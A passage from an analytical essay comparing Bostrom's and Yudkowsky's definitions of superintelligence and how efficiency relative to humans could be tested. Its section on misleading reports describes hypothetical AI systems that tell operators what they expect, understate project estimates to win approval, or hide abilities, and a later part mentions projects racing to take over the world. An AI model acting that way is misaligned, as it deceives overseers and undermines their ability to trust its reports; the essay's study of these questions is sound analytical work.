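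The table shows how both wordings apply to five cases. For the two game programs, it covers only the game, since neither is a candidate for superintelligence as a whole.

| Case | Does it greatly exceed people? | Is it efficient relative to them? |
|---|---|---|
| A Go program that beats every professional but misjudges large loops of stones | Yes, in ordinary games | No, relative to players who know about the loops |
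| A perfect tic-tac-toe program | No, because careful people also play perfectly | Yes |
| A system slightly better than the best experts in every field, with no mistakes that they could correct | No | Yes |
| A mind that reasons like a skilled person but a thousand times faster | Yes, at tasks with a deadline | Perhaps, relative to people with the same deadline; no, relative to people with years to check its work |
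| A large company | Yes, compared with one person, at work that many people can share | No, because outsiders can see some of its mistakes |

Neither wording implies the other. The Go program has a large lead but isn't efficient, while the tic-tac-toe program and the system slightly ahead of the experts are efficient without having a large lead.

### Adding up domains

To apply "virtually all domains", a tester has to count domains, and the result can depend on how she divides them. Suppose a system is far better than people at every text task and worse at every image task. On a list of nine text tasks and one image task, it is far ahead in 90% of domains. If the tester splits the image task into nine (reading maps, recognising faces and so on), the same system is far ahead in only half.

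In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that this problem has no solution. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort or weight them. One model could give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give it a very different score.

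Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", combining superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same domain. For example, an image program might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think such an error alone shows a lack of general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions and would look just as foolish to a creature that didn't.

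This criticism applies only partly to efficiency, because efficiency involves no total score. A tester examines each domain separately, so she doesn't have to decide how much skill with text makes up for poor skill with images. She still has to draw the boundaries between domains, but splitting a domain into nine can't make an efficient system inefficient. For example, if people can't improve the system's answers to any image question, they can't improve its answers to image questions about maps.

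The strawberry error counts against efficiency if people can predict it. That doesn't contradict Chilson and Schwitzgebel, since a system can have outstanding general intelligence and still make mistakes that people could correct. But if they are right about strange intelligence, perhaps no system will ever be efficient in every domain. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human minds and AI systems are built differently, and unqualified efficiency requires that people have no advantages.

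This prediction is less secure than their point about scales. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet people have no advantage left in long division. A difference in design makes odd gaps likely in the first versions of a system, but it doesn't show that developers, or the system itself, will never close them.

### Refuting and confirming

To say an AI is efficient relative to humans is to say that no human can reliably correct it. One reliable correction would refute this claim, but no finite number of failed attempts could prove it.

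Establishing that a correction is reliable takes some care. On Arbital, Yudkowsky mentions traders who make steady money by selling options, contracts that may oblige the seller to pay out a large sum. When such a strategy looks simple and never seems to fail, he suspects it will sometimes lose everything it has earned.

A critic of an AI system can have a misleading record for the same reason. If a town has a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $100 million in damage, and no damage otherwise, an estimate of $1 million for next year's damage is exactly right on average, but a critic who always calls it too high will be right in 99 years out of 100.

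Now suppose that experts have examined 300 of a system's decisions, which testers picked independently and at random, and haven't found a valid correction to any of them. Let p be the share of all the system's decisions that the experts could correct. The chance of 300 clean results in a row is then

(1 − p)^300.

If p were 1%, this chance would be about 5%, and a higher p would make the chance lower. So the testers can be 95% confident that experts could correct no more than about 1% of the decisions. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this limit approximately. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 decisions.

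This calculation assumes the experts notice every mistake they can correct. If they were tired and noticed only half, the limit would be 2%.

It also applies only to decisions like the ones in the sample. Suppose the dangerous loops appear in one ordinary game of Go in 10,000. A random sample of 300 games has a 97% chance of containing none, and the program will look efficient. The sample correctly showed that loops are rare in ordinary play, but an opponent who knows about them can set them up deliberately.

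A deliberate search has no comparable formula. If ten specialists spend a month looking for a weakness and find nothing, nobody can convert that into a percentage, because an eleventh specialist might think of something they didn't. Years of close study by professionals and enthusiasts didn't uncover KataGo's trouble with loops. Testers can only report who searched, for how long, and with what tools and access.

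### Fixing a margin and a list of tasks

The claim that a system "greatly exceeds" humans is hard to refute, because a defender can call any failure one of the permitted exceptions. It is also hard to confirm, because a sceptic can always ask for a larger lead. Agreeing on numerical thresholds would reduce both problems.

Suppose testers agree to call a system superintelligent if it makes at most a tenth as many errors as the best specialists on at least 90% of a list of 10,000 tasks. They draw 300 tasks at random, and the system achieves this margin on 285 of them, or 95%. Allowing for chance, the share for the whole list is probably between 92% and 97%, so the system passes despite the 15 failures. But if a specialist could reliably do better than the system on even one of those 15 tasks, the system wouldn't be efficient across the list.

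Bostrom's wording is therefore easier to confirm, but only as the testers have chosen to interpret it. Another group might require the system to make a hundredth as many errors as specialists, or leave out tasks on which specialists make no errors and no system can achieve the margin. The result also applies only to the tasks on the list. A developer who knew the list could train the system on those tasks and pass without improving it much elsewhere.

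Testers could relax the efficiency requirement in the same way. They might call a system efficient if a named panel of experts, given a day per case, improves its score by no more than 1% on average. Testers could confirm this as easily as the numerical version of Bostrom's definition, since they can estimate the improvement and its margin of error from a sample. There is a precedent in limit hold'em poker, where researchers showed that the remaining error in their solution was small without claiming that it was zero.

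But the panel's 1% threshold is as arbitrary as Bostrom's "greatly". Efficiency has a sharp threshold only if that threshold is exactly zero, and no sample can confirm that a value is exactly zero.

The relaxed test of efficiency also takes more work than measuring a lead, which requires only the scores of the system and the specialists. To measure the value humans add, testers must also find the best way to combine the two, because a poor combination makes the specialists look less useful than they are.

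### Outcomes that nobody observes

A larger sample helps only if the testers can find out what happened. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, are sceptical about superintelligence because some gaps in knowledge, which economists call identification problems, don't shrink as data accumulate.

One of their examples is a May 2024 poll. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted answered, and 54.4% of those supported Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't answer, his support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Contacting a million more people wouldn't narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same.

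Pollsters arrive at a single figure by assuming that people who don't answer resemble those who do. Dominitz and Manski don't find this credible and prefer to assume a limit on how much the two groups differ. If the groups differed by at most ten percentage points, for example, Trump's support would have been between about 45% and 64%.

An AI system that had only the poll couldn't narrow the range by thinking harder. It could still be efficient, because people wouldn't know whether its figure was too high or too low. Bostrom's definition is harder to satisfy here, since the evidence may not allow any system to do much better than people. If many important questions are like this one, efficiency is the more sensible standard, because it doesn't require a system to know things that nobody could work out.

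Missing outcomes also make efficiency harder to test. Suppose a bank uses a program to forecast whether applicants will repay a loan. The bank lends to 80% of them, and the forecasts for those borrowers are right on average. The program forecast that 60% of the rejected applicants would repay, but since they never got loans, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 100%. Averaged over all applicants, the forecasts could be as much as 12 percentage points too high or 8 points too low. The bank could narrow that range by lending to some of the rejected applicants at random, but not by collecting more years of the same data.

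Choices raise a further problem. Decision theorists agree that you should reject a dominated option, meaning one that never does better than a particular alternative and does worse in at least one possible situation, but they disagree about how to choose among the rest. Suppose a small order of stock will earn a shop $50,000 whatever happens, while a large order will earn $40,000 if demand is weak and $100,000 if it is strong. Nobody has good grounds for assigning a probability to strong demand.

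Under maximin, a respectable decision rule, the shop chooses the option with the best worst case, which is the small order. Under minimax regret, another respectable rule, it chooses the option that minimizes its largest possible regret, meaning how far it could fall short of what it might have earned. That is the large order, which could leave the shop $10,000 short, compared with $50,000 for the small order. If an AI system follows one rule and its critic follows the other, they will disagree without either having made a mistake.

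Yudkowsky's definition avoids this by comparing expected utilities, but that requires a probability. Here the large order is better only if the chance of strong demand is above one in six. If nobody can justify a probability, only a dominated choice is clearly a mistake.

Dominitz and Manski also predict that the current kind of AI won't do better than people at finding credible assumptions about missing data. Their main evidence is that published machine-learning methods usually fill the gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. This is good evidence about those methods, but weaker evidence about what a language model would suggest if a pollster asked it how people who ignore polls differ from people who answer them. Dominitz and Manski accept that some future kind of AI might find an approach that people can't currently imagine.

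### Unknown goals and misleading reports

Claims of instrumental efficiency depend on knowing the system's goal, but some systems may not have goals in the required sense. One commenter on Arbital doubted that any reasonable definition of "the goals of google maps" would make the program efficient. A chatbot might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No numerical ranking of outcomes fits these choices, so the chatbot has no utility function and "the best strategy for its own goals" has no meaning. Bostrom's wording works better for such systems, because the testers choose the tasks and the scoring.

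If the system has a goal but nobody knows what it is, testers can infer a goal from some of its decisions and use it to judge its other decisions. They can also look for choices that are bad for every plausible goal. If the delivery robot could have taken a route that was quicker and used less battery power, it made a mistake whether its goal was to save time or power.

The epistemic half of the definition has a similar problem, because people can see only what a system reports, not what it believes. Arbital warns that an AI with a realistic understanding of psychology could guess what its operators expect to see and show them that.

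A report can fail the epistemic half of the definition while satisfying the instrumental half. Suppose a planning system estimates that a project will take ten weeks but reports eight, because managers are more likely to approve short projects. They eventually notice that projects take 25% longer than the system reports, so its reports aren't epistemically efficient relative to the managers. But its internal estimate may be accurate, and if its goal is to get projects approved, reporting a low figure may be its best strategy.

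Anyone who relies on the system's reports should therefore test the reports themselves. A claim about what the system privately believes is testable only if researchers have some independent way to find out. Otherwise, someone defending the claim could excuse any bias in the reports as a deliberate lie. Deception can also distort tests of Bostrom's wording, since a system that hides its abilities will look less capable than it is.

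### Plans that people can't judge

Yudkowsky's phrase "the best strategy you can think of" is ambiguous when people can list options but can't rank them. Suppose a chemist writes down 1,000 compounds that might treat a disease. An AI system picks one, and years later another compound on her list turns out to work twice as well. She had thought of a better strategy, but she couldn't have known which of the 1,000 it was. Since the definition excludes lucky guesses, "think of" has to mean "identify as better".

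People may also misjudge a good plan. Arbital compares them to someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. He might not recognise it as a way to cool a room, even if told that it was one, and would probably prefer a large fan. Under the rule for efficient agents, he should defer to the blueprint's designer, but he can do that only if he already has reason to think the designer is efficient.

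A record of successful plans would give him such a reason, but only if he could see their results. If he could build the machine, he would soon feel the cold air. But if a plan takes thirty years, or can be tried only once, he may never learn whether his own idea was better. Bostrom's wording has the same problem, because an examiner who can't judge a plan can't tell how far it exceeds a human one.

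### A standard that moves

A system can stop being efficient relative to humans without getting any worse if humans gain better tools. Carlsen, for example, isn't efficient relative to an amateur using Stockfish on a phone.

The tool can even be a second copy of the same program. If a chess engine plays better when it runs for an hour than for a minute, someone who runs the second copy for an hour can improve on the moves that the first makes in a minute. Almost any system that does better with more computing will therefore be inefficient relative to people who have the same system and more computing. The only exception would be a system whose choices were already as good as its tools could make them.

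Bostrom's wording has a version of the same problem, because a superintelligence that everybody can use may not greatly exceed the people using it. But a slightly better tool will rarely reduce an enormous lead to a small one, while it can easily help people find a single improvement, which is enough to refute a claim of efficiency.

The standard can also fall. If doctors stopped reading X-rays because a program did it for them, their skill would decline, and in twenty years they might no longer notice its mistakes that today's radiologists would catch. The program would then have become efficient relative to doctors without having improved.

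One solution is to fix the comparison group, for example as specialists in 2026 with reference books and a week per case, but no AI. Results from different years are then comparable. Someone deciding whether to keep a human check today would learn more from a comparison with today's people and whatever tools they have. A tester needs to say which comparison she is using. What people have learned from machines complicates both. Pelrine, for example, learned the loop attack from another program's games.

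### Whether anything changes at the threshold

An Arbital commenter objected that even a perfectly testable threshold might be unimportant, arguing that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. The commenter and the person who replied are both unnamed in the archived thread, though the commenter addresses the entry's author and the reply reads like Yudkowsky's.

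The critic considers efficiency a fundamental threshold for only one measure, which is how hard it is for people to do anything useful. The critic thinks that neither the safety problem nor economic value changes in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way.

A calculation supports the point about economic value. Suppose a program checks insurance claims, each mistake costs the insurer $500, and a human reviewer who would catch every mistake costs $20 per claim. Dropping the reviewer saves money once the program's error rate falls below 4%. At that point she could still correct up to one claim in 25, so the program is far from efficient relative to her. Reducing the error rate from 1% to zero would save the insurer another $5 per claim, the same as reducing it from 3% to 2%.

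An AI could also pose a risk before it is efficient relative to humans. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* describes an entity that could reshape humanity's future for better or worse without surpassing people in every intellectual activity. It also notes that an AI below human level might improve itself until it far exceeded that level.

In another Arbital discussion, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2015) uses a calculation to show that a small shortfall may matter little in a contest. He uses "efficiency" in a different sense, to mean how much a system achieves with given resources. In his example, two projects are racing to take over the world, and their productivity typically differs by chance by a factor of two in either direction. A project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of being the more productive one. He adds that the disadvantage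 would grow over a longer contest if luck evened out.

The critic in the efficiency thread goes further and says that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. As a first step, the critic is willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate. A comment under Arbital's list of advanced abilities adds that Yudkowsky often treats safety problems as hard because an AI is not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour. An efficient system would at least not misunderstand people in ways they could foresee. A system that is brilliant at engineering but poor at understanding people might do great damage while trying to help.

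According to the reply, efficiency is often more than an argument needs, but the concept is still useful for distinguishing important superintelligences from weaker things such as corporations. The critic had already rejected that point, arguing that aligning an organisation's values with ours would be much the same problem whether or not the organisation was efficient.

The reply is less convincing in its claim that an AI that is efficient in no domain is irrelevant because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. KataGo is superhuman at Go without being efficient there, and an AI could be equally uneven in every domain that matters.

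Yudkowsky concedes much of the critic's case in his entry on superintelligence, where he writes that many or most problems in AI alignment should first appear before an AI is fully superintelligent. He recommends naming the particular ability that causes each problem, because superintelligence is usually sufficient for the problem to arise but rarely necessary.

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* follows this advice by matching levels of ability to particular worries. Once an AI is about as good as people, people can no longer count on winning a contest against it. Once it performs as well as exceptionally competent people, it will probably see any strategy they see, so this level is a slightly weaker substitute for efficiency. Only a very large lead is a reason to expect the AI to win from a bad starting position.

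The substitute is enough for many of the arguments in which Yudkowsky uses efficiency. Suppose someone predicts that an AI running a factory will never notice that it could make more paperclips by buying a second machine. We can doubt this by assuming only that the AI is about as good at running factories as a competent manager, who would notice within a week. We need to assume full efficiency to doubt a prediction that the AI will overlook something that only one person in the world has spotted.
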